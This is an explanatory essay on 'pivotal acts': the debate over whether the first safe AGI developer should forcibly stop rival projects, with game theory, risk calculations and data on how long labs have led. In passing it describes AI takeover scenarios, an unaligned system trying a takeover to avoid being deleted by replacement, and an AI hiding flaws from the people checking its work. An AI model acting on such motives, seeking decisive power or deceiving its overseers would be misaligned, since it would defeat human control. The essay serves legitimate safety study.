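# Pivotal acts and the race to build AGI

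## What a pivotal act is

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a large action that lastingly improves humanity's prospects, usually one that a developer would carry out with the first powerful AI system it can control. Several developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and one may get there before the rest. If its system does what it is told, that developer has to decide what to do about the others, who are still building and may be less careful or less lucky. The option people discuss most is stopping them from building AGI.

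Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as capable as skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it cannot do other cognitive work such as drafting a lease. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people across the same tasks.

An AI system is aligned if it acts as its developers intend, even when it is powerful enough to do otherwise. The second condition is the hard part. A cashier who never steals while the manager watches may be honest or may be waiting for a chance to steal, and the manager finds out which only after leaving the cashier alone with the money.

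Each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. A game can have more than one. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, because a driver who switched sides alone would crash.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each player does better by cooperating if the other cooperates, so each needs to trust the other. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the other gets nothing. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either race or hold back for the sake of safety. The payoffs below are A's, on an invented scale where higher is better,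 and B's mirror them.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Hold back | Race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 rather than 3 if B holds back and 2 rather than 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. The trust dilemma swaps only the top two payoffs, so each gets 4 if both hold back and 3 for racing alone. This makes mutual restraint an equilibrium alongside mutual racing. Whether restraint can be an equilibrium therefore depends on whether developers would rather win alone or hold back together, and what the winner intends to do to the loser directly affects that preference.

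### The definition and why it is "guarded"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the term in 2015 in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The entry now defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The figure indicates the scale of the effect. A pivotal act is the good counterpart of an existential catastrophe, whose harm would still matter after the same length of time. Nobody can check a forecast that long, so the working test is whether an event decisively settles a win for humanity or drastically raises the chance of one, which the entry describes as upsetting the gameboard.

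Yudkowsky labels the term "pivotal act" as "guarded". According to the companion entry *guarded definition*, when somebody expects pressure to stretch a concept, they reserve a word for its narrow core, and others should then not stretch that word. In the entry's example, Alice argues that shoppers are natural objects, so their choices in a supermarket are natural selection, and a fund for evolutionary biology should pay for her study of them. Bob's group coins "ecologically natural selection" for birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then claims that the new term covers supermarkets too, she commits what the entry calls an unusually strong discourtesy.

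The pressure Yudkowsky had in mind also came from grants. Suppose a funder who fears that advanced AI could wipe out humanity offers money for "AI safety". Researchers will be tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on robotic trucks and unemployment, or one on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. If asked how unemployment is relevant, an applicant can argue that it slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but so many other things affect goodwill among nations that the research would change it very little. Yudkowsky calls this a bait and switch, where the bait is the survival of humanity and the switch is to ordinary research that academia would have done anyway.

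He concedes that this qualitative sorting would be unnecessary if anyone could put solid numbers on how much each project helps, but he thinks that unlikely. An obvious objection is that the hard problems may be too hard to make progress on. He answers on Arbital that this does not by itself justify the paper on trucks, which makes sense only if no neglected and tractable project would help more.

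### The test cases

The first example is a hypothetical AI that fails the test. Its builders distrust it so much that they only let it search for proofs of theorems they chose beforehand, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A simple program checks each proof and then destroys it, so no human reads anything the AI wrote. The builders learn only that a given theorem is provable. This may well be safe, and it would be very useful to mathematicians. But nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world, and the other AI projects would continue as before. Yudkowsky says that if someone found a spectacular use for the device, MIRI would give it higher priority.

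The second case qualifies as a pivotal act. An AI that follows instructions can build molecular machinery, but its makers have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, then use the device to upload fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of thought takes less than four days. This doesn't yet save the world, since the researchers still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. But they are no longer racing everyone else at equal speed, so they have time to check their work. The upload therefore changes the best strategy for everyone concerned. Without the AI there would also have been no uploads at all, so these fifty don't merely add to a larger pool.

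For a third illustration Arbital has a deck of cards, aimed at people who say that companies will build voice assistants because customers want voice assistants. The aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones bad, and the dealing goes on until an ace turns up or some card stops the deal. A voice assistant is a non-ace. However many of them come first, the aces are still in there. Several special cards then mark out the concept:

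- A joker that keeps any ace from ever appearing is hugely significant, though not necessarily good.
- A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. This is the card that stands for the fifty uploads.
- A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable and not pivotal.
- A card that makes the dealing 1% slower does not count at all.

The definition is vague about shifts between one point and eighty, where its only guidance is the word "drastically". It also excludes projects that each shift the odds by one point, even though eighty of them would together have the same effect as the pivotal card. If such projects exist and their effects add up, the term draws attention away from them.

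Yudkowsky draws the line anyway because of limited AI, meaning systems that their builders deliberately confine to narrow tasks. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe but useless, so the question is whether some act is big enough to be pivotal and yet narrow enough that an AI built for that act alone would be much safer than a general one. Without a strict standard for "big enough", any harmless gadget would seem to qualify.

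### The change of November 2021

For its first six years the term also covered disasters. The original entry defined a pivotal event as anything, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later, and its examples included both human uploads and a misaligned AI taking over the universe. On 16 November 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, edited the entry with Yudkowsky's agreement so that "pivotal" referred only to good events. Bad ones are now called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant event" covers both.

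Bensinger's reason was that people kept asking how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, and the answer depends heavily on whether wrecking the world counts, because wrecking it looks far easier than saving it. Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good cases, but few people used it, and "pivotal" still covered both good and bad cases. In texts from before the edit, a "pivotal" AI may be one that kills everybody.

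### A broad sense and a narrow one

Even after the edit, people use the term in two ways. The broad sense is the one on Arbital, where the examples include raising human intelligence well above today's maximum, uploading people, and using nanotechnology to make either possible. The list also includes preventing the rise of all hostile superintelligences, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. It does not include curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A world government with a strong monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

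In the narrow sense, a pivotal act is one that stops other AGI projects. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal Act Intentions*, criticises plans to use a safe AGI to "forcibly shut down all other A(G)I projects". The stock example, "burn all GPUs", is a plan of this type.

In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, Johannes Mayer (2023) complains that people hear "pivotal act" and think of an AGI taking over the world. For him, an act is pivotal if it moves humanity out of danger, whatever the means. A global institution that effectively regulated AI would count. So would an article so clear that nobody who read it could build a misaligned AGI by accident, if it reached everyone in a position to build one. But Mayer grants that keeping misaligned AGI from ever arising takes a great deal of control over the world, whoever holds it, and that most of the pivotal acts he can think of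 end with some powerful controlling structure. This helps explain why people drifted to the narrower sense of the term, even if it is a misreading.

An act can be pivotal in either sense without being pivotal in the other. Fifty fast uploads are pivotal in the broad sense even if every rival project is still running. Shutting down all rivals can fail the broad test because the effect may not last. If someone destroyed the world's AI chips once, factories would make more, as a commenter under Mayer's article pointed out. A delay of a few years counts only if somebody has a plan for using that time to reach a lasting solution.

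The narrow sense drives the debate about racing. A developer that comes second loses some profit and pride if the winner only cures diseases, but it loses its project and any say in what follows if the winner shuts down every other project, even when the winner's AI is perfectly safe. A forum post, *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, represents this with a two-player model. Its simplest version assumes that whoever develops a friendly AI can immediately control all other AI development. Catastrophe is worth −1 to both players and the status quo is worth 0. A rival's success is worth less than one's own and can be worth as little as just above −1, so a player can regard losing to a safe competitor as nearly as bad as catastrophe.

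An act that is pivotal only in the broad sense may still threaten a rival. The rival might fear fifty researchers thinking 10,000 times faster than its own staff about as much as it fears sabotage, and Mayer himself says that a fast enough upload could probably gain control of the world directly. Still, creating an upload leaves the rival's laboratory intact, and the upload's owners can choose whether to go further.

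### Does the term mislead?

In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raymond Arnold (2022) suspected that most people had picked up the term from context without reading the original entry, and were misusing it to mean anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. He recalled hearing almost nobody use the term before 2020, and said it spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations on alignment in late 2021.

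In the comments under his post, one reader refused to finish the Arbital entry, objecting that nobody can make a usage rude just by declaring it rude, and that the "AI alignment researchers" whose habits it reports were probably half a dozen people at MIRI. Another suggested that a term that needed so much guarding was a bad choice from the start, and that a drab one like "gigayear benefit" would have been harder to stretch to other meanings.

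A third commenter wanted to drop the concept as well as the word. He argued that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to imagine heroic acts, which is mostly not how complex systems become safe. Commandos storming the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but nuclear plants are safe because they have layers of defence at many points, each of which keeps a failure from spreading. He also challenged others to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

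A defender of the term found this much too general. In his view, AGI destroys the world by default, and no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without large, deliberate interventions. People can't use a rule of thumb about heroism to recognize an exception to it, however well the rule has held up, and the lack of precedents is weak evidence when the technology itself is unprecedented. The critic replied that smooth paths are quite plausible, because aligned systems may perform better, which would give developers a commercial reason to pursue alignment. He did not claim that this incentive would be enough. The two disagree about how AI development will go, and a definition can't settle that. Arnold took a middle position, arguing that those who reject the frame should stop using the word rather than dilute it, but that they still need to explain how the period of acute danger ends,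 because many vaguely helpful plans do not together end the danger.

A commenter on Mayer's article raised the same objection, writing that many separate steps could reduce the risk if AI improves over months or longer. Mayer answered that any series of steps can be given a single name, just as "upload a human" is already shorthand for thousands of operations. This saves the concept but broadens it. If a plan of any length, spread over any number of people, is one act, then a gradual accumulation of small improvements is an act too, and the guard against pools with many inputs excludes little.

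The number of steps in a plan may be the wrong thing to argue about. In a later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees that humanity should make a large change of course, but he objects to getting all of it from one "agent-like entity", whether a person, an institution or an AI system. Giving a long plan a single name does not answer his objection, because one laboratory can carry out a thousand-step plan as unilaterally as a one-step plan.

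## The argument that the first safe AGI must stop the others

The best-known case for stopping every rival project is the one Yudkowsky made in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Most of the list is about the difficulty of alignment, but a handful of points are about the other developers. Together they give an argument with four premises:

1. The ability to build AGI spreads. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others are able to, and weaker ones follow.
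2. One unaligned system is enough. If it is sufficiently capable, it kills everyone, and nobody gets a second try.
3. A safe system that leaves the other developers free to continue only delays this, because one of them will eventually build an unsafe one.
4. No AI that is too weak to be dangerous can do anything strong enough to stop them.

Yudkowsky concludes that whoever first controls an AGI must act while few others have one, and use it to do something large enough to stop the rest. The system they use would, in his view, kill everyone if they had aligned it badly.

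He expects this spread because GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI systems, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. A developer can therefore build AGI with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. He doesn't derive the figures of two years and five developers, but the argument could hold with quite different ones, as long as leads are short and other developers keep catching up.

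Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, dismissed this point in the comments as an answer to "a particular bad plan", in which everyone simply decides not to build AGI. Another commenter thought Hubinger was too dismissive, which seems right because a time limit constrains good plans too.

The second premise comes from how Yudkowsky imagines humanity losing to such a system. Without having to win battles, it would acquire technology that no longer depends on human industry, and everyone on Earth might then fall dead within the same second. Engineers usually learn from failures, and they can still do that with weaker AI systems, but nobody would be left to learn from this one.

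People often ask him why developers can't stick to harmless uses of AI. He answers that a harmless system, like Arbital's painted rock, does not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He had said that the lab's leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz restated the argument in *On AGI Ruin* and made explicit a further assumption that AGI will arrive mostly on schedule, safe or not, unless a pivotal act stops it. This assumption rules out stopping it through treaties or regulation. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an anonymous participant suggested that the trouble sounded like a failure of coordination. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but that Earth would never do this. He said that,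 given any level of coordination he found remotely plausible, "we have a technical problem".

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a strong enough act is to burn all the GPUs in the world. He says he does not advocate this, but uses it as a "mild overestimate" of the power needed to keep anyone else from destroying the world in the next six months or three years. The copy of the essay on MIRI's website uses the phrase "pivotal use" for an act this powerful.

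He wouldn't want it done, partly because tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over a complicated open world, and aligning a system for that job would be needlessly hard. He also wanted an example he could honestly disown when somebody took offence, since all the pivotal acts he knows of lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can respectably discuss. He says he can disown this one only because it overestimates what is needed. If burning the GPUs were the smallest act that would work, it would be the right answer and he would have to defend it.

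Yudkowsky has said that he has another act in mind, one that is easier to align but also outside the Overton window, and he has not said what it is. His denial therefore gives a rival little reassurance, because a leader that won't burn the rival's chips may still intend something comparable and secret.

The measure does have a practical use in testing alignment proposals. Yudkowsky asks how a proposed method would help align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many proposals fail this test, either because the system they describe can't do anything that powerful, or because it can and the method no longer makes it easy to align. In the version of GPU-burning that he counts as pivotal, nanomachines also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, so AGI development stays suspended until someone unlocks it.

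Yudkowsky has since openly advocated a different kind of force. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), he called on governments to agree on a moratorium, track all GPUs sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under this proposal, states would act before anyone has AGI, which fits the exception he had already made for a worldwide halt.

### Why a weak AI would not do

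In a pivotal weak act, developers would end the race to build AGI by using a system too weak to hurt anyone. They could then take their time aligning a stronger one, which would let them avoid the hardest part of the problem. Yudkowsky says that no such act exists and that there is no reason to expect one.

If people could work out and carry out the act themselves, they could do it now, without waiting for AI. They can't, he says, because the developers they would have to stop don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. The AI must therefore contribute something its makers were not close to finding. But a system that can do that against unwilling opponents is too capable for weakness to keep it safe. His example of an idea within the Overton window is having GPT-4, then unreleased, post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thought this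 would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook's laboratory, or an open-source group a year later.

Training makes this worse. Developers usually make a system reliable by letting it fail in a safe setting, often millions of times. They can't rely on repeated failures when the task is building nanotechnology or burning all GPUs, and people would notice the first attempt at burning GPUs. Nor can they run a lethal system, see whether it kills them, and correct it afterwards. The system has to learn good behaviour in safe conditions and keep it in very different, dangerous ones. Yudkowsky compares a running AGI of this kind to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown.

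He would count it as a success if someone could get a powerful AGI to carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

Yudkowsky supports his claim that there are no weak pivotal acts partly by noting that people have looked for them and found none. This is modest evidence, since few people had looked by 2022. His reasoning about unwilling opponents is stronger. It shows that a weak AI can't overpower rival developers, but not that it can't help persuade or equip governments, which could already overpower those developers. Yudkowsky thinks this hope is idle, but he bases this on a judgement about politics.

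### Six later projects

Suppose one developer has a safe AGI, and six others will each build an AGI later. Each of the six has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that nobody survives. The chance that all six turn out safe, and humanity survives, is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The leader could instead try to stop all six with an act that kills everyone if it fails. If the act has more than a 53% chance of working, it looks safer than letting the six continue.

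The required chance of success falls further if the act can fail harmlessly, leaving the six projects where they were. Success then raises the chance of survival by 47 points, from 53% to 100%, and disaster lowers it by 53 points, to zero. The act therefore improves the chance of survival whenever its chance of success times 47 exceeds its chance of disaster times 53. An act that works 20% of the time, kills everyone 15% of the time and otherwise does nothing would raise the chance of survival from 53% to about 55%.

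The chance that all the projects are safe also falls as their number grows. It is 12% with twenty projects instead of six, and it approaches zero if the same fixed risk is repeated indefinitely. This is why the steady arrival of weaker developers is so important to Yudkowsky's argument.

But the 53% depends heavily on what one assumes about the six.

| Assumption about the six later projects | Chance that all six are safe |
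|---|---|
| Each has its own independent 10% risk | 53% |
| It is equally likely that everyone's risk is 1% or that everyone's is 19% | 61% |
| Either all six are safe (90%) or all six fail (10%) | 90% |
| They hurry, and each risk rises to 20% | 26% |
| They get help, and each risk falls to 2% | 89% |

The projects' risks of failure are probably not independent. Developers read the same papers, hire from the same pool and may rely on the same alignment technique. If the technique works, it probably works for most of them, and if it has a hidden flaw, only the first failure matters. In the extreme case where the projects all succeed or all fail, six are no more dangerous than one, and the act has to succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth trying. Any flaw in the shared technique would also be in the AI that the leader is about to use against its rivals.

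The simple sum also assumes that rivals won't react to the plan. If they learn of it and cut corners to finish first, as Critch fears they would, their risks rise before the act takes place. This makes the act look better, because it now has to beat only 26%. A leader who did the sum at that point could wrongly conclude that the plan was needed because of a danger the plan itself had created.

Finally, the calculation leaves out other ways the leader could reduce each rival's 10% risk. If sharing a safety technique cut that risk to 2%, sharing it alone would give an 89% chance of survival, and an act of force would need to be very reliable to do better.

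### Christiano's answer

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, replies that there are other ways to lower the risk. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) first concedes that an AI takeover could be abrupt and leave little chance to resist. He thinks people would have very little chance of keeping control of their future if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running on a server farm. He also accepts that not building powerful AI is a hard policy problem, and that countries have often failed at similar problems when the stakes were clearer.

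Still, he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because the total risk can fall a long way without any single act being pivotal. Aligned systems can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly. They can also consume what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively, for example by securing vulnerable computers and making easy money first.

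Humanity could in principle survive an endless series of AGI projects without anyone stopping them. Suppose the next project has a 10% risk of destroying the world, and the lessons from each project halve the risk of the next, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The chance of surviving the whole series is then about 81%. This requires the risk to fall faster than the technology spreads. Christiano thinks the risk could fall a long way, while Yudkowsky thinks later developers would destroy the world before it did.

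Christiano also disputes that a single system would suddenly overwhelm a helpless world. He expects that by the time an AI can defeat humanity with nanotechnology, earlier AIs will either have killed people in more mundane ways or have greatly advanced human research. In the second case, the first AI with that ability would face defenders with much better tools than today's.

A commenter under *Pivotal Act Intentions* suggested what a safe leader could do in such a world. It could deploy vaccines against new viruses, help people trade and compromise so that fewer conflicts arise, and threaten to shut down any AI that actively tried to harm many people, which breaks fewer norms than shutting down everyone in advance. Its advantages in the market and in research might let it grow faster than the others by peaceful means, in which case a later, smaller project could win only if attack were much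 easier than defence. But the commenter also noted that safety takes time and money, so more careless projects might overtake a safe leader, and was unsure which effect would be stronger.

Defenders of pivotal acts expect careless projects to win the race to build AGI. In the comments under Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one defender predicted that safety-conscious projects would be much slower than the others. He expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first one, unless a pivotal act or process came first. He also noted that "safer" can mean either causing less harm directly or reducing harm overall. When American regulators blocked early COVID-19 tests, they made it less likely that a test would harm someone, but the lack of testing did far more harm. A cautious AGI project that does nothing about the others may likewise avoid causing harm itself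 without reducing harm overall.

### Would the defences go up?

Another reply to Christiano accepts that aligned AIs could in principle use up the free energy, but doubts that their owners would let them. A commenter under Christiano's list gave three reasons:

- People may not trust even an aligned AI enough to let it secure their nuclear weapons or improve itself without limit, while an AI out of control would not wait for permission.
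- Some defences would break laws and norms. If the only protection against self-replicating machines were defensive machines that spread through the biosphere, crossed borders and harmed wildlife, the commenter doubted that anyone would release them.
- Attack and defence can be different tasks. No human wants to strip the oxygen from the atmosphere, so a well-behaved AI doesn't use up that opportunity by taking it first. It has to prevent it, which may be much harder.

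In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) reaches a similar conclusion. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The workable options he sees are extreme, and include building a massive defence system and forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI. If he is right, a policy of gradual defence might end in something much like a pivotal act.

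Yudkowsky made the same point against Critch, who had sketched a future "immune system" for the internet that would include a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such things are scary, and that a plan can sound gentler simply because it is vague. It is fair to ask for these details, though Yudkowsky hasn't described his own preferred act either.

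There is also some doubt that one unaligned system is enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers systems that turn against people early, when they are no stronger than humans. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months might prefer a small chance of takeover to certain deletion. Others might misjudge their strength, or want something short of world domination. Many such attempts would fail, and the failures would give people the warning that Yudkowsky says they won't get from a truly dangerous system. But each attempt would still carry some risk, and these risks would add up, just as they do over many projects.

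### Force, policy and the starting odds

Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would require a laboratory to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In his scenarios, the laboratory uses this power for a fairly limited policy, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano objects that the same power would let the laboratory impose any world order it liked, and that states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He finds it odd to prefer this route to ordinary policy work. He admits that success by ordinary means would be historically unusual, but he rates its chances much higher than Yudkowsky rates humanity's.

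Defenders reply that everyone who talks about pivotal acts imagines a world where most institutions don't care about the danger. A commenter under *Pivotal Act Intentions* argued that calling something the United Nations' job is little use if you can't convince the United Nations, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another commenter described a trade-off between political and technical skill. A person who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill, and a ruler of the whole world would need no technical skill. Since neither is plausible, any real strategy needs some of both, and having less of one means needing more of the other. Critch liked this framing. It also makes the argument less absolute, because the AI needs less power as political support grows.

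The case for a drastic act also depends on the chance of surviving without it. Christiano put the chance of losing control through misalignment closer to 20% than 99.99%. If the chance of surviving without the act is 80%, an act that kills everyone when it fails has to work more than 80% of the time to improve the odds. If the chance is 1%, almost anything is worth trying. One critic commenting on Critch's essay argued that this difference in starting odds explains much of the disagreement, and gave deliberately planned pivotal acts only a 2–5% chance of being the solution. The defender he was arguing with rejected the idea that a pivotal act is a desperate gamble, and compared it to a specific key needed for a specific lock. He also suggested looking for gentler options, such as fast uploads of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AGI projects and intervene more precisely than by destroying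 everyone's hardware.

### Help from AI that is not yet dangerous

The claim that no weak pivotal act exists looks most open to challenge when the AI's job is research. Christiano expects AI systems to speed up alignment work well before they become catastrophically dangerous, by proposing ideas, finding problems in them and suggesting changes. He also thinks Yudkowsky's point about training misses how people will build such systems. Developers can train an AI on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects that start out with many humans involved, without having to make it fail at nanotechnology a million times.

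A reader of *AGI Ruin* proposed a specific version, in which a confined model, clever enough to be useful but not clever enough to deceive the people overseeing it, would write the alignment textbook that ten mathematicians of Terence Tao's calibre would produce in twenty years. Human experts would then check the book. The textbook would not stop rivals by itself, but it could lower everyone's risk or make it safe to build a more powerful model.

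Much then depends on whether people could check the AI's work. Yudkowsky doubts they could. Christiano answers that in almost every field of research, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Sceptics point to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before someone found the error. Kempe's mistake was an honest one, and a flaw that an AI hid deliberately would presumably be harder to find.

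The training argument also has a stronger form than the one Christiano attacks. One commenter under his list, without much confidence in the reading, took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI trained on easy tasks will either be too weak for the hard one or have learned general intelligence along the way, in which case it will kill its makers when they set it to work. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress might be gradual until a system can do research on its own, and then jump to superintelligence. A plan that relies on AI research assistants would then need developers to stop just before the jump, when going further is easy and rivals may not stop.

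### The deployment problem

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took a position between the two in 2022. He accepts most of the danger that Yudkowsky describes but dislikes the pivotal-act framing. He says the leading developer faces a "deployment problem". If it deploys a powerful AI too fast, it may cause a catastrophe, but if it waits, a less careful developer may cause one. Even if its own system is safe, it has to decide what to do about the other developers. He compares this to a race through a minefield where a single mine can kill all the runners.

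Karnofsky wants cautious developers and governments to stay strong enough together to contain the incautious ones. They can do this by preventing the deployment of dangerous systems or by preventing deployed systems from causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's argument omits the second option. If safe AIs have already patched most security holes, an equally capable rogue AI will find fewer of them, and competition from safe systems will make it harder for the rogue AI to earn money or win allies. Karnofsky also wants developers to share safety methods widely, guard their models against theft, measure and demonstrate the dangers, and make deals with each other to avoid a race.

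But his plan still includes stopping people. In his account, tests and voluntary commitments gradually turn into regulation and treaties, and governments watch for dangerous projects abroad as the United States watches for secret nuclear programmes. He thought governments might have to take drastic action on limited information if disaster seemed imminent. So he keeps a large part of Yudkowsky's conclusion, but has a coalition that includes states do the stopping, and only after a long effort to make it unnecessary.

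Karnofsky's plan needs the cautious side to stay ahead, which may be difficult even if alignment takes little extra effort. He found the situation nerve-wracking even if a safe system takes only 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because so many developers might try to build one without the extra 10%. Deals between developers help only if the developers want to slow down, and he has since come to doubt that they do. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, strongly rejected the view that everyone in AI wants to slow down but feels forced to race.

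Karnofsky also noticed a problem with doing the six-project calculation in practice. In theory, a developer should deploy its system when waiting is riskier than acting. To judge that, it has to estimate, from poor information, how safe its own AI is and how dangerous and how close the others are. He expected developers to lean towards the convenient conclusion that their own systems are safer and that they should deploy them.

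## Whether a leading developer could stop its rivals

These arguments all assume that the first developer with a safe AGI could stop the others. Its rivals include some of the world's largest companies, and the governments of the United States and China would be unlikely to let anyone shut them down. The developer would need a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination".

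A developer attempting a pivotal act may have only the more modest aim of deciding who builds AGI. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, one reader argued that a project wouldn't need to control most of the world's economy, and that control of something narrower, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano objected that a developer with that much power could impose far more than a ban on building AGI.

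### How a short lead might grow

The usual mechanism is AI that does AI research. Each improvement makes the AI better at research, so the next improvement comes sooner. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects runaway progress once AI systems are as good at this work as today's human researchers. The same systems could also work on chips, robots, materials and weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe and then criticise the rest of the argument, in which AGI automates most labour, whoever controls it pulls far ahead economically and technologically, and military superiority follows.

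Suppose, for illustration, that a leader's AI makes its research ten times faster, and that its only rival is four months behind. Over the next four months, the leader does research that would have taken 40 months at the old pace, while the rival finishes building the same AI. The rival's research then becomes ten times faster too, so it will need four more months to reach the leader's current position. The leader is still four months ahead, but it can now do ten times as much in those four months as it could before.

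For a sense of scale, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro 37 months later, so the gap in the example is slightly wider than the gap between those two models. Small changes to the example move the result a long way:

| Change to the example | Leader's advantage when the rival's speed-up begins |
|---|---|
| No change | 40 ordinary months |
| AI can't speed up half of the leader's research | 7 |
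| The rival uses the leader's products and covers its last four months three times faster | 13 |
| The rival steals the leader's model after one month | 0 |
| The leader's speed doubles every month after the first | 150 |

Some research time is spent waiting, for example for a training run to finish. If waiting takes up half the time, making the rest ten times faster less than doubles the overall pace. The rival may also benefit from the leader's progress before its own speed-up begins. Grace made the related point in the comments that if most of a project's early improvement comes from the outside world, the outside world must be improving about as fast as the project.

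The last row is closest to the scenario that worried Bostrom. If the rival follows the same path four months behind, the gap keeps growing and after four more months reaches 2,400 months of progress at the ordinary rate, or 200 years. Either this is an intelligence explosion, or a monthly doubling should not be extrapolated for that long.

Christiano added a dissenting note to Grace's summary. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them, and that a small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than everybody else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

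Christiano's figure assumes a much smaller industry than today's. Aguirre puts annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars. A project with a budget of $100 billion would need a hundredfold jump to match the output of Christiano's team. That is still far more than the tenfold speed-up in the example, and that speed-up applies only to research.

### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a level exists. The owner of very advanced AI might be able to dominate a country that had only today's systems, but not one with slightly weaker AI. To dominate its rivals, the leader might need to be at level 30 while they are at level 15.

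On this view, a lead equal to 40 months of ordinary progress may not be enough to stop rivals. A country with GPT-5.5 Pro would have better programmers and analysts than a country with only GPT-4, but it could hardly disarm that country. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because neither model can design and build weapons by itself, and the next 40 months' worth of research might produce a system that can.

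Physical production would slow the leader down too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies affected military power and thought it rather unlikely that AI would quickly bring dominance. On their view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Even if a leader could design a better drone in an afternoon, it could still need months to build a million of them, especially if robotics keeps lagging behind software.

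### Leads so far

In practice, leads have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026 it reported that GPT-4 had led the index for 352 days after its release. Another 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

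These figures measure how long each model led, but for a pivotal act the laboratory's lead matters more. That lead can last longer, because a laboratory can replace its own leading model, and it has sometimes lasted six or seven months. OpenAI's o1 displaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. By Epoch AI's scores, a series of OpenAI models also led from April to November 2025.

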